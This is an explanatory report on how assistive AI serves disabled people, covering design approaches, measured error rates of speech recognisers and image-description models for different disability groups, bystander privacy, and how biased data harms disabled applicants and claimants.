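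In ability-based design, Wobbrock and colleagues want the system to adapt to the user rather than the user to the system. With traditional assistive technology, a person whose abilities don't match the product has to find and obtain an add-on that makes them "seem normal" to it. An ability-based product might instead adapt automatically, as the Supple interface generator did, let the user or a helper configure it, or come in several versions. An add-on is still acceptable if it matches the user's abilities well and isn't a burden to get.

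They say that universal design aims to serve the greatest possible range of people, while ability-based design aims for the closest possible match for each person. They regard ability-based design as one way to achieve the ambitions of universal design.

They also apply the approach to people in disabling situations, reasoning that a design for someone with one arm may help a parent carrying a baby. They don't claim that the two experiences are alike, but Hamraie's worry about added value applies here too, because the parent is limited only until they put the baby down.

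A more basic difficulty is measuring ability. *Characterizing "Motor Ability" for Ability-Based Design* (2024) notes that existing accounts of the approach do not define "ability", and that other disciplines define and measure it in different ways. The choice affects how well a design fits its user. If a woman's hands shake only when she is tired, buttons sized from a test she takes when rested in the morning will be too small for her by the evening. Treviranus's second proviso, that the person directs the process, would at least let her overrule the result.

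### When one group's feature is another group's barrier

The curb cut is an example of conflicting needs. A blind person with a cane can use the curb to tell where the sidewalk ends, and a smooth ramp removes that warning. Many cities now replace the warning with textured paving at crossings, so in this case an addition to the design could meet both needs.

Other conflicts are harder to remove. Hamraie describes Deaf Space, an architectural approach that uses wide, round rooms so that people can sign to each other and keep eye contact. The same layout may be harder to navigate for people used to straight corridors. But Hamraie warns against treating such conflicts as proof that resources are too scarce for everyone to have access.

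Software avoids many of these conflicts because each user can have different settings. One viewer turns on captions, and another, who finds moving text distracting, leaves them off. The conflicts return when people share a device. Suppose a voice assistant in a care home lounge waits four seconds before it treats silence as the end of a request. The pause helps a resident who stutters, but a resident with memory problems may forget what she was asking for while she waits. The shared assistant needs either a compromise setting or a way to identify who is speaking.

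People with different needs can also share one model. When developers retrain a speech recogniser, its overall error rate may fall while it gets worse at understanding one group. Trewin and colleagues therefore recommend continued monitoring and periodic tests. An individual setting, such as larger text, would not reveal or correct this decline.

### When a bystander pays

Sometimes a design harms people who don't use it. Face recognition could tell a blind office worker who has come into the room, which a sighted colleague can see at a glance. *Fairness Issues in AI Systems that Augment Sensory Abilities* (Findlater, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) points out that such tools differ from much other AI because they supply information that non-disabled people already have. Equality is a good argument for these tools, but the camera also films everyone else in the room.

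Findlater and colleagues ask whether the software should identify only people the user knows well, or also distant acquaintances, online friends, celebrities and strangers. Equality seems to support identifying the first few of these groups. Sighted people recognise faces they have learned, but they can't name every stranger on a train, so an app that did would give its user an ability sighted people lack.

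Age, gender and race are more difficult. Sighted people constantly judge these from appearance, and a blind person could fairly ask for the same information, but Findlater and colleagues note that AI systems have known biases here and that someone has to decide which labels to apply to other people. Safety is a further complication, because Trewin and colleagues suggest that face and image recognition could help blind people find a police officer or detect someone posing as an official. Reading a badge or recognising a uniform might often be enough for that, without a database of faces.

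Bystanders seem fairly willing to make allowances. In one study that Findlater and colleagues cite, onlookers were more accepting of a head-mounted display with a camera when they thought the wearer had a disability, and more accepting still when they knew the device was assistive. In another, sighted people were more willing to share personal details with visually impaired co-workers than with sighted ones. But this general willingness does little to protect someone with a particular reason to stay unidentified, such as a woman hiding from a violent former partner. Bystanders also need to know that the wearer is disabled to make the allowance, so the wearer loses some privacy too.

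Laws in several US states require everyone in a conversation to consent to an audio recording, which could prevent a deaf person from using a tool that listens for important sounds. Findlater and colleagues suggest an exception for "assistive use", modelled on the rules that let service animals into places where other animals aren't allowed.

The comparison with guide dogs works better for entry to buildings than for data, because a guide dog doesn't record the people it meets. A narrower exception could require the device to process all data itself, store nothing about strangers and name only people who have agreed to be named. Even then, the device would have to scan every face to find those people.

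### Sign-language gloves and the work of access

In April 2016, two University of Washington undergraduates, Navid Azodi and Thomas Pryor, won a $10,000 student prize for SignAloud, gloves that translate sign language into text or speech, according to the American Academy of Audiology's *SignAloud Invention* (2016). My Modern Met's *University Students Designed Gloves That Translate Sign Language Into Speech* reports that they wanted to help people who sign and people who don't communicate with each other. The video of the gloves was popular on social media.

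Deaf writers were much less impressed. In *Deaf People Don't Need New Communication Tools*, Lu (2016) argued that everyone else needs them. A Deaf contributor to The Daily Dot wrote that such devices seem to improve accessibility in principle but are usually very inconvenient and rarely work efficiently.

Part of the problem is linguistic. Gloves can record only what the hands do, so even perfect tracking would miss part of a signed sentence. The blog Donders Wonders explains that facial expressions can have grammatical functions in sign languages, that the torso and mouth also matter, and that signers combine these elements at the same time instead of producing one sign after another.

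The other objection would apply even if the gloves translated perfectly. Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) argue in *Definition drives design* that assistive AI can put more of the work of access on disabled people, even when universal design inspired it. The gloves require Deaf people to conform to a world that treats hearing as normal. The signer has to wear the device and deal with its mistakes, while the hearing person only has to listen and then replies in speech, which the gloves do not translate. By the standard of Wobbrock and colleagues, this burden is misplaced.

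Glove designers can reply that most shop assistants and bus drivers will not learn to sign soon, and that a device could help in the meantime. The makers of EnableTalk, a similar product, said that hearing-impaired athletes at their school had confirmed the need for a way "to communicate more fully with the world" (quoted in Patheos' *EnableTalk Gloves Worn on the Wrong Hand?*). In *Gloves that Translate ASL to Speech*, a message to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's mailing list, Foster (2016) argued that nobody can say the gloves suit the whole Deaf community, but that they could be useful to a person who wanted them.

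Signing gloves might also suit some people who can hear but have difficulty speaking, and the blog post *Signing Gloves* (2017) recommends them for some in this group who use signs or devices to communicate. The gloves would let them sign to anyone who understands English, without an interpreter, but would not help people whose poor motor control makes their signs unclear.

These replies justify offering gloves to people who choose them, but not presenting the gloves as the solution for Deaf people or using them as a reason not to provide an interpreter. The athletes did need to communicate, but there were other ways to do it, including having a hearing person type on a phone. Mack and Tian argue that the prize-givers could have consulted at least one Deaf person about SignAloud, and that the university press offices could have checked their claims with the Deaf community.

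Newer systems translate in the other direction, turning videos and announcements into sign language. The organisation that publishes the video can then handle the translation, and the Deaf viewer needs no special equipment. Even so, many Deaf and hard-of-hearing people are sceptical of sign language technology, according to Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community* (2026).

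### Four rules for choosing

When a design cannot suit everyone equally, its makers need some rule for choosing, even if they never state it. Suppose a bus company wants a speech recogniser for its information line. Of every 1,000 callers, 900 have typical speech, 60 stutter and 40 have slurred speech. The table shows how many callers in each group three products understand at the first attempt. (All the figures are invented.)

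| Product | Typical speech (900 callers) | Stutter (60) | Slurred speech (40) | Total understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 864 (96%) | 42 (70%) | 16 (40%) | 922 |
| B | 837 (93%) | 48 (80%) | 24 (60%) | 909 |
| C | 792 (88%) | 45 (75%) | 28 (70%) | 865 |

If the company wants to help the most people, it buys A, which understands 27 more callers with typical speech than B does, but 14 fewer disabled callers. Helping the most people is an attractive rule because it counts every caller equally, but it can let a small gain for a large group outweigh a serious loss for a small one.

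If the company puts the worst-off group first, it buys C, which works best for people with slurred speech. These callers have the most trouble with the line and may have few alternatives. But choosing C over B helps only four more of them and fails 48 other callers, three of whom stutter. Applied strictly, this rule sets no limit on how much others may lose for a small improvement to the worst-off group.

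A guaranteed minimum is a compromise. If the company requires at least 60% for every group, that rules out A, and it would choose B over C because B understands more callers. But the result depends heavily on the number. A minimum of 65% would select C, and one of 40% would allow A again. The company would have to explain why its minimum was good enough, preferably to the people it affects.

The fourth rule is to give users a choice. The company could buy any of the three products and let callers type, press keys or speak to a person instead. Trewin and colleagues recommend typed input as an alternative to speech, and say that users should be able to opt out of having AI interpret them. Such choices would help people whose speech none of the products can recognize. But, as with the clinic's booking agent, offering a choice is fair only if the alternatives are equivalent, and it doesn't help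 people who can't choose, such as bystanders.

Trewin and colleagues also say a model that interprets speech or gestures should work well for "as many groups as possible". Counting groups instead of people changes the result. If "well" means at least 75%, A works for one group, while B and C each work for two. The count also depends on how finely one divides people into groups, and a person who both stutters and has slurred speech may not be in any of them.

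The seven principles most clearly support offering people a choice. Flexibility in use calls for a choice of methods, and the guidelines on equitable use call for the same means of use where possible and equivalent means otherwise. These guidelines also conflict with simply helping the most people, since designers are supposed to avoid segregating or stigmatising "any users". That wording suggests some minimum for everybody, and the guidelines go further for privacy, security and safety, where they require equal provision. But the principles don't specify an acceptable error rate or how much slower an "equivalent" service may be.

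The principles give no priority to the worst-off group and no method for weighing one disability group's needs against another's when a design cannot meet both. A bus company that followed them would have good reason to offer a text service but would still not know whether to buy B or C. Because the principles concern users, they also offer no guidance on how much privacy a stranger should lose so that a blind person can know who is there.

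## How well does assistive AI work for different disability groups?

Assistive AI works well for people whose speech is mildly slurred and for blind people who want a general description of a clear photograph. It is much less reliable for people with severe speech impairments and for blind people who need an exact detail, such as the dose on a box of tablets. There is far less evidence about sign-language recognition and communication aids.

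### The predictions from 2019

In their 2019 roadmap, Guo and colleagues went through the main types of AI and predicted which disability groups each type would fail. These are the predictions closest to assistive technology:

| Type of AI | Whom it might fail | Expected problem |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | People with slurred speech or a deaf accent, and people who speak through a communication aid | Their speech differs from the speech that most recognisers learn from |
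| Image and text recognition | Blind people, and people whose hands shake | Models learn from sharp, well-framed photographs by sighted people |
| Gesture recognition | People with a tremor or a missing limb | Their movements differ from the expected ones |
| Spelling correction and search | People with dyslexia | The software may not recognise dyslexic spelling |
| Speech output | People with intellectual disabilities, and blind people | The standard speed may be too fast for some and too slow for others |
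| Chatbots | People who communicate in sign language or pictures | The software expects written or spoken language |

More broadly, Guo and colleagues also expected that people with rare or multiple disabilities would be hard to include, and that the usual error scores would not show how a mistake affects someone who cannot check the output. Researchers have since tested the predictions about speech and images in some detail, and the results largely support them.

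### Counting a recogniser's mistakes

Most studies of speech recognition report the word error rate. Researchers compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count the differences:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

If a woman says "Please move my appointment with the doctor to Friday" and the software writes "please move appointment with the daughter to to Friday", it has deleted "my", substituted "daughter" for "doctor" and inserted a second "to". Three errors in nine words is a word error rate of 33%.

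Word error rate counts the three errors equally, although only "daughter" would confuse a receptionist. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the transcript with the higher error rate is the one that keeps the meaning. One recogniser turned "how do you spell exercise" into "how do you feel exercise", an error rate of 20%, while another produced "how to spell exercise", an error rate of 40%. The challenge therefore also used a semantic score, which estimates how much of the meaning survives. The two measures gave very similar rankings across 29 systems, so word error rate is a good way to compare recognisers, even though it is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is usable.

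For typical speech, the best recognisers now have error rates of about 2% when people read aloud and 5–12% when they speak spontaneously, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026).

### Slurred speech

Dysarthria is slurred, slow or imprecise speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. It is common in people with cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a form of motor neurone disease), and after a stroke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested how well eight commercial services transcribed recordings of eight people with dysarthria in September 2025. The lowest word error rate was 0.9% for mild dysarthria, 17.7% for moderate and 51.8% for severe.

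Someone with mild dysarthria could therefore dictate a letter and correct a word or two, while someone with severe dysarthria might find it quicker to type with one finger. The best service also depended on the speaker. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts audio, did best of the services on mild dysarthria, so a clinic that tested only people with mild dysarthria would have picked the wrong service for its other patients. GPT-4o's error rate on severe dysarthria was 60.1%, partly because it sometimes switched to other languages. Instructing it to transcribe the English word for word cut that to 52.9%.

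These results come from only eight people: two with mild dysarthria, two with moderate and four with severe. Even among the four with severe dysarthria, the average error rate across services varied from 49.3% for one person to 77.5% for another. Alsayegh and Masood also left out utterances of one or two words, such as "stop", so their figures may not apply to someone who uses short commands to control the lights.

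### The Speech Accessibility Project

For years researchers had too few recordings to do much better. Between 2008 and 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for training and testing speech recognisers on dysarthric speech held 22 hours of recordings from 16 people, according to Zheng and colleagues. The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had collected recordings from about 2,000 people by September 2025.

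Its 2025 challenge gave competing teams part of this collection. The full challenge dataset held about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. The organisers tested each team's recogniser on speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. The baseline, OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 with no extra training, had a word error rate of 17.82%. Twelve of the 22 teams beat it, and the winning team reached 8.11%. A newer version of Whisper did worse than the baseline, at 22.81%, so developers who install an upgrade without testing it on these speakers may make their product worse for them.

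The winning score mainly reflects how well the system recognised people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied about three-quarters of the speech because the project was recruiting only them when it made most of the recordings. Even so, the top five recognisers had a higher average error rate for people with Parkinson's disease (10.06%) than for people with ALS (7.36%), possibly because the speakers with ALS in the test varied less. The test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke for Zheng and colleagues to analyse those groups separately.

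The project's second challenge has a different mix of speakers, and only 13 of the 193 in the test set have Parkinson's disease. It is one of 16 competitions at the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry with a word error rate of 11.69%, against a baseline of 21.53%. These figures do not mean that recognisers have become worse since 2025, because the speakers differ.

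Nguyen and colleagues also broke down their results by condition, using a separate panel of 41 people whose speech the recogniser had not been trained on. They calculated error rates by character instead of by word, which usually gives a lower rate. "Fine-tuning" here means further training on impaired speech.

| Condition | Speakers | Character error rate before fine-tuning | After | Share of errors removed |
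|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.51% | 4.76% | 37% |
| ALS | 10 | 8.60% | 4.95% | 42% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.73% | 7.00% | 52% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.37% | 8.49% | 58% |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.59% | 8.56% | 58% |

With so few speakers, the exact figures are uncertain, especially for stroke. But Nguyen and colleagues' larger analysis of 124 people also found that fine-tuning Whisper most helped those whose speech it transcribed worst. On sentences new to the fine-tuned model, errors fell by 20% for the group Whisper had transcribed best and by 41% for the group it had transcribed worst, whose character error rate dropped from 51.9% to 30.6%.

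Tests can easily overstate a speech recogniser's accuracy if they reuse sentences from its training data. When new speakers said sentences from the model's training data, its character error rate was 2.58%, compared with 6.42% for new sentences. Nguyen and colleagues also tried several changes that made no difference on average but made recognition worse for slow or severely affected speakers.

According to the Speech Accessibility Project (2025), Microsoft used the project's recordings to improve its commercial Azure speech service, with accuracy gains of 18% to 60% depending on the speaker's disability.

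### Stuttering

There are two correct ways to transcribe the speech of a person who stutters. If a man says "I I want the the b-blue one", someone reading his dictated email needs "I want the blue one", while his speech therapist may need every repetition. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 freely available speech recognisers against both kinds of transcript, using interviews with people who stutter.

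NVIDIA's Canary was the most accurate at transcribing the intended words, with a word error rate of 13.85%. Another NVIDIA model was the most accurate at transcribing the exact sounds, at 17.2%, but it ranked only fifth for the intended words, at 27.43%. The results differ because Canary uses the words it has already transcribed to predict the next one, so it tends to smooth over repetitions. The other model relies more on the sound at each moment and tends to keep them.

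Smoothing sometimes produces new mistakes. When one speaker repeated part of a word in "just kind of bureaucratic stuff", Canary transcribed the phrase as "just kind of your bureaucratic self". The recognisers performed best on drawn-out sounds and worst on repeated parts or groups of syllables, so two people who stutter equally often can get quite different results.

Canary's score is not far above the 5–12% for spontaneous typical speech, although the recordings differ. Other recognisers did much worse, and the two weakest got more than 70% of the intended words wrong. Toyin and colleagues found that researchers often do not say which kind of transcript they used, which makes published scores hard to compare. The 2025 challenge scored each utterance against both kinds and kept the better result. This favours the software, and a person who stutters cannot tell from a low score whether their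 repetitions will appear in their emails.

### Deaf people who speak

In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to give spoken commands to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. It understood ten of them without error. It did not understand two of them at all, and often failed to respond even to its wake word. Word error rates for the other eight ranged from 0.61% to 30.91%, so an average would describe hardly any of the 20 participants.

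Several participants were astonished that Alexa understood them. One said, "I could have been doing this all along." Years of bad experiences, or warnings from other people, can evidently discourage someone from trying a product that would work for them.

Participants also tried a touchscreen on which a language model suggested commands. Although 45% found it the easiest method, more than half were negative about touch as an alternative to speech. Many wanted to keep their hands free, for example while cooking.

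Short commands are also easier to recognize than conversation, because the range of likely requests is limited. Captioning a work meeting involves transcribing long sentences, names and technical terms.

### Training a recogniser on a group or on one person

Fine-tuning adapts an existing recogniser to speech that it handles badly:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large amount of general speech.
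2. They give it a recording of the new kind of speech, together with the correct transcript.
3. A training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that transcript more likely.
4. It repeats this for many recordings, and the developers then test the model on recordings it has not met.

If a speech recogniser is trained on recordings from many people with similar disabilities, a new user can benefit without any setup, because the people who made the recordings have already done that work. Nguyen and colleagues used about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. Their live versions ran on ordinary processors with a typical delay of about a second, so this kind of recogniser doesn't need expensive hardware once it is trained.

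*Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that a model trained only on stuttered speech had the lowest error rates on both stuttered and fluent speech, beating a model trained on a mixture of the two. This suggests that making a model better at unusual speech need not always make it worse at ordinary speech, so a company may not have to choose between its customers. A single result in one language doesn't rule out that trade-off elsewhere. Where it does occur, a company could run a separate recogniser for some customers, but the system would need a way to identify them.

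Fine-tuning a speech recogniser on one person can capture speech habits that nobody else shares. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) describes a captioning system that adapts to a deaf speaker in this way. A hearing partner corrects the captions of the deaf person's speech, a language model writes short sentences containing the misrecognised words, and the deaf person records them. The system then retrains the recogniser on these recordings in less than a minute.

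Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people tested Wu and Jain's speech recognition system by reading scripts aloud. After each person recorded about five minutes of extra speech, the median word error rate fell from 49.5% to 34.5%, and the rate fell for all 12 participants. About a third of the words were still wrong, which would make a meeting hard to follow. Wu and Jain used a small version of Whisper because it retrains quickly, and a larger model would probably have started with a lower error rate.

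Collecting five minutes of speech also took much longer than five minutes. Participants made about 43 recordings each, and their hearing partners made an average of 72 corrections or marks per session. Some found the recording tiring. They were willing to do it for work meetings, where mistakes matter more, but less so for casual conversation. DeVries and colleagues did not test existing personalised products because participants would have had to spend hours training them.

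People who need a device to recognise only a few phrases may benefit more from recording their speech for training. In a separate test by Nguyen and colleagues, the 30 speakers with the most errors had a character error rate of 29.03% on new sentences but only 5.84% on sentences they had recorded for training. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers picked these speakers by the same model's errors. Still, it suggests that someone with severe dysarthria could train a device to recognise "turn off the heating" long before it could transcribe a letter.

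A personal model may also go out of date. ALS progressively weakens the muscles used in speech, so someone who records their voice in January may have to record it again by summer, when recording has become more tiring. Giving a general model information about the speaker would be easier, but *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that such models fail to use this information well.

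### Describing images to blind people

Guo and colleagues predicted that image recognition would work less well on photographs taken by blind people. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on blind people's photographs of household products. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, recognised 98% of the products in good photographs. Its accuracy fell to 75% when a photograph had a flaw such as blur, rotation or bad framing, and to 69% when it had several. Sighted people could recognise the products in some photographs where all four models failed, so those photographs did contain enough information to identify the product.

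Curved labels and nutrition facts panels caused particular trouble. These are common on food and medicine, where mistakes can be dangerous. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 86 blind and low-vision people (45%) said they would usually or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label.

AI apps now give blind and low-vision people very good general visual descriptions in ordinary use. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks and recorded 551 uses. The researchers rated the descriptions' accuracy at 2.9 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.96 for an older model in their previous study.

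The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of the 626 questions participants asked, the app answered 22.2% incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. That is about seven wrong answers per person in two weeks. The app did worst on questions about text and graphics, with errors in 34.6% of answers. Many of the errors were small, such as a wrong house number or 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants nevertheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

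Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so error rates may now be lower. But all 20 participants in the diary study were experienced users of such apps, and beginners might take worse photographs and ask less precise questions.

Surveys can show whether the errors matter in people's lives. In *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 adults, 1,070 of them disabled. The foundation says that people could take part online, by phone or in American Sign Language, and that the questions were in plain language. A standard web form would have left out some of the disabled people the survey was about.

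Among blind and low-vision users of AI image description, 21% said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted disabled users and 9% of non-disabled users. Heavier use may explain part of the difference, since 51% of the blind and low-vision group used image description every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Blind people also use it for more serious tasks. One person asked an AI tool for help with tax forms that a screen reader couldn't read, and avoided serious filing mistakes only by checking with a human.

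### Why a blind user may not notice an error

Sighted people can check a description by looking at the picture, but blind people need other evidence, such as a packet's shape or smell, a second photograph or another person's opinion. These checks work well for large mistakes, such as confusing a tin of soup with a tube of ointment. They are less reliable for small ones, such as confusing two strengths of the same tablet, which may come in identical boxes.

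The errors people catch are therefore often the absurd ones. A participant in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey asked how to use a skin medicine, and the AI replied that the dose was four tablets, chewed twice a day, which the participant knew at once was wrong. If the AI had said to apply the ointment three times a day instead of once, the answer would not have seemed odd. In an older experiment that Garg and colleagues cite, blind people noticed only half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even when they tried again.

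In the survey, 59% of disabled users of image description called it "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of non-disabled users. For captions, the figures were 50% of disabled users and 59% of non-disabled users. This may be because a tool can seem more accurate to people who have fewer ways of discovering its mistakes. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that blind users sometimes treat AI as more authoritative and reliable than it is.

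The models' confident tone adds to the problem. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University tested models on tasks that visually impaired people had said they would use them for, including some questions that could not be answered from the picture. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist on the team, said that the hardest questions often received the most confident answers (Hildebrandt, 2026, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*). If a label is too blurred to read, a good assistant would say so and ask for another photograph.

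Another approach is to show users where several AI descriptions of one image disagree. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) found that this made blind people more sceptical. Disagreement is a useful warning of a possible error, but agreement is weaker evidence that a description is correct, because models trained on similar photographs may make the same mistake. Comparing descriptions also takes time, and a user who distrusted every answer would lose much of the tool's benefit.

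### Captions, sign language and communication aids

Deaf people who rely on captions also have difficulty checking what was said. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 13 of 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing caption users (24%) said that an AI mistake had harmed them, compared with 14 of 315 non-disabled users (4%). One caption user got the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. The group of caption users was small, so the 24% is a rough estimate, but the gap is large.

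Most caption users in the survey (64%) thought human captions were better than AI captions. But human captioners are expensive and have to be booked, while AI captions are available for a chat in a corridor. So a deaf employee might reasonably want AI captions there and still expect the employer to pay for a human captioner at an important meeting.

Sign-language recognition would let people use a voice assistant without speaking. The participants in the Alexa study all used American Sign Language at least some of the time, and most were very interested in it. In an earlier study that DeVries and colleagues describe, 23 deaf people signed commands to Alexa while a hidden human interpreted the signs. The participants rated this method 71.6 out of 100 for usability, compared with 61.4 for Alexa's own touchscreen feature. The result is good evidence that people want sign-language recognition,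 but it doesn't show that a machine can do it well enough.

Hanuschock and Silverman heard from only 27 users of communication aids, such as speech-generating devices. Most (82%) said that other people always or mostly understood the device's voice, but 26% rated its quality as bad or very bad, and 22% said it did not represent them at all. Users also asked for better inflection, faster output and better prediction of what they want to say.

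These opinions were about the devices as a whole, so they don't show how accurately the AI predicts words. One survey participant confirmed another of the 2019 predictions, reporting that AI captions are "horrible" at transcribing speech from some communication aids. In a video meeting, a colleague reading the captions may therefore not understand a person who uses such an aid, even if everyone else does.

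### Who has gained, and who is missing

People with severe speech impairments have gained a great deal from fine-tuned speech recognition but are still the worst served. In the analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, the character error rate for the hardest group was about 50 percentage points higher than for the easiest group before fine-tuning and 29 points higher afterwards. People with mild impairments gained little because their error rates were already low. For blind people, general descriptions have improved a lot, but the exact details they often need have improved less, as far as anyone has measured.

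We don't know how well assistive AI works for some disability groups because the main speech and image tests leave them out. These groups include people with dyslexia, people whose tremor affects gesture controls, and people with intellectual disabilities, except for speakers with Down syndrome. The Speech Accessibility Project started recruiting people who stutter and deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers only in 2026. It records adults in the United States and Canada, but could not recruit in Illinois, Texas or Washington because of those states' privacy laws. Such laws protect people's voices from misuse, but can also keep them out of the data needed to make speech recognisers work for those people.

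Even groups that attract a lot of research may not get the tools they want. A review cited by the American Foundation for the Blind found that only 38 of 646 studies of assistive AI for blind and low-vision people involved them in early design. Most studies dealt with handling objects or getting around, but blind and low-vision people said they most wanted help with reading text and detecting obstacles.

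Most of the evidence is also in English, with exceptions such as the Indonesian study and the 70 hours of stuttered Mandarin used in *STEAMROLLER* (2026). The Copenhagen researchers found that image models were less consistent in other languages, and that some replied in English to questions in another language. A blind person who speaks only Indonesian may therefore find that a tool works less well than the English results suggest, or get an answer they cannot understand.

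The people who depend on a tool most often can also end up doing the most work to use it. A speech recogniser can be cheap to run, but people with unusual speech may have to spend hours training it, which other customers never have to do. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used captions every day, 47% had to request them or set them up at least half the time.

It is harder to predict how well assistive AI will work for people with multiple disabilities. Two of the 20 people in the Alexa study were deafblind, which is too few to support any conclusion about deafblind users. A blind man with slurred speech and a tremor might ask an app about a medicine label. If the app understood 70% of his questions (an invented figure) and answered 67% of those correctly (roughly the rate in the diary study), he would get a correct answer only 47% of the time (0.70 × 0.67). His tremor would also blur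 the photograph, which would probably lower the 67%. Separate tests of speech recognition and image description would not measure how often he gets the right answer.

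## How does biased data harm disabled people?

Biased data can cause an AI system to rank a disabled applicant below an equally qualified rival, miss the evidence for a benefits claim or treat a harmless remark about disability as abuse. Bias can enter without anyone intending it, when developers define the problem, gather data, decide which past answers count as correct, clean the records or choose the features a model will use. Most experiments that measure the harm concern hiring.

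### One benefits office, three tools

Newman-Griffis and colleagues imagine a government office that wants software to find the relevant evidence in each claim for disability benefits and show it to a human assessor. What counts as relevant depends on what the designers think disability is. Besides the medical and social models, the researchers consider a relational model, on which disability arises through people's relationships, their support and their political power. The same request then leads to three different tools:

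| Definition of disability | What the tool looks for | Where it looks | What it may recommend next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Impairments that match the official criteria | Medical records, application forms, expert assessments | More medical screening |
| Social | Barriers to work and daily life | The claimant's own account, assessments of everyday activities, sensors in the home, medical records | More information from the claimant, or a professional assessment of what they can do |
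| Relational | Gaps in support and resources | Health and social services records, the claimant's account of the help available | Other programmes and services |

Suppose a woman with severe arthritis lives up two flights of stairs and has no diagnosis that meets the official criteria. The medical tool flags nothing for the assessor. The social tool flags the stairs, and the relational tool might flag that the neighbour who used to drive her to work has moved away. A man with chronic pain, by contrast, could have a qualifying diagnosis but few difficulties because of medication and good support, so his claim would look stronger on the medical definition than on the social one.

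This is a thought experiment, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues know of no AI tool built explicitly on the relational model. It is still useful, because a programmer could check every line of the medical tool's code and never discover why the woman with arthritis lost her claim. The office may also not be free to choose its tool. If it holds only medical records, it would have to change what it collects before it could build the other two.

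Newman-Griffis and colleagues think it would be inappropriate for AI to decide eligibility directly. Even for a tool that only helps an assessor, they suggest accepting some irrelevant material, because the assessor can more easily discard a useless page than notice that one is missing.

### Who is missing from the data

*The promise and peril of AI for disability health equity* (Dalal, Teodoro and Rivas Velarde, 2026) cites an analysis in which fewer than a third of 1,297 datasets from 133 low- and middle-income countries included questions about disability. Some health records leave disability out, and large surveys may miss people who live in institutions or group homes, or who have complex communication needs.

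Datasets that do cover disability often use different categories. One may combine intellectual and developmental disabilities, while another separates them and a third puts people under "other". Researchers sometimes use substitutes, such as searching medical notes for words related to wheelchairs. That search would miss someone who can barely walk but doesn't use a wheelchair.

Data can also cover the wrong people for the task. Newman-Griffis and colleagues give the example of records of curb cuts and stairs near people's homes, which officials collect only for those who already receive disability benefits. These records cannot help assess a first claim, because new claimants do not have them. What a record contains can also depend on who writes it. A healthcare provider who asks set questions about daily life may note different priorities from those the patient would have named.

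### When the "correct" answer is unfair

Developers usually train a model on past cases, each with an answer for the model to reproduce. For a hiring model, the answer might be whether the employer invited the applicant to an interview. If employers discriminated against disabled applicants, those decisions count as correct answers in the training data.

Researchers can estimate how much employers discriminate by sending out matched applications that differ in one characteristic. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 169 sets of such experiments, which found that disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. At that rate, an employer that interviewed 30% of non-disabled applicants (an invented figure) would interview about 18% of equally qualified disabled ones. A model that learned to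 predict these decisions accurately would score disabled applicants lower. It would also do well in testing, because developers usually take the test cases from the same hiring records.

More data of this kind would not help, because the model would only learn the employer's habits more precisely. Unfair answers in the data are therefore harder to deal with than missing people, and a developer who treats both problems as a shortage of data may make matters worse.

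The answer may also be a poor measure of what people want. Dalal and colleagues describe a rehabilitation program that counts a patient as a success if they can walk again, regardless of whether they have returned to work, school or community life. A patient who goes back to her job in a wheelchair would count as a failure.

### Deleted records and revealing features

Machine learning often treats disability as an "outlier", according to a 2018 paper by the accessibility researcher Shari Trewin, cited in *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025). An outlier is a person whose data are very different from most other people's, and analysts often delete such records because some of them are mistakes.

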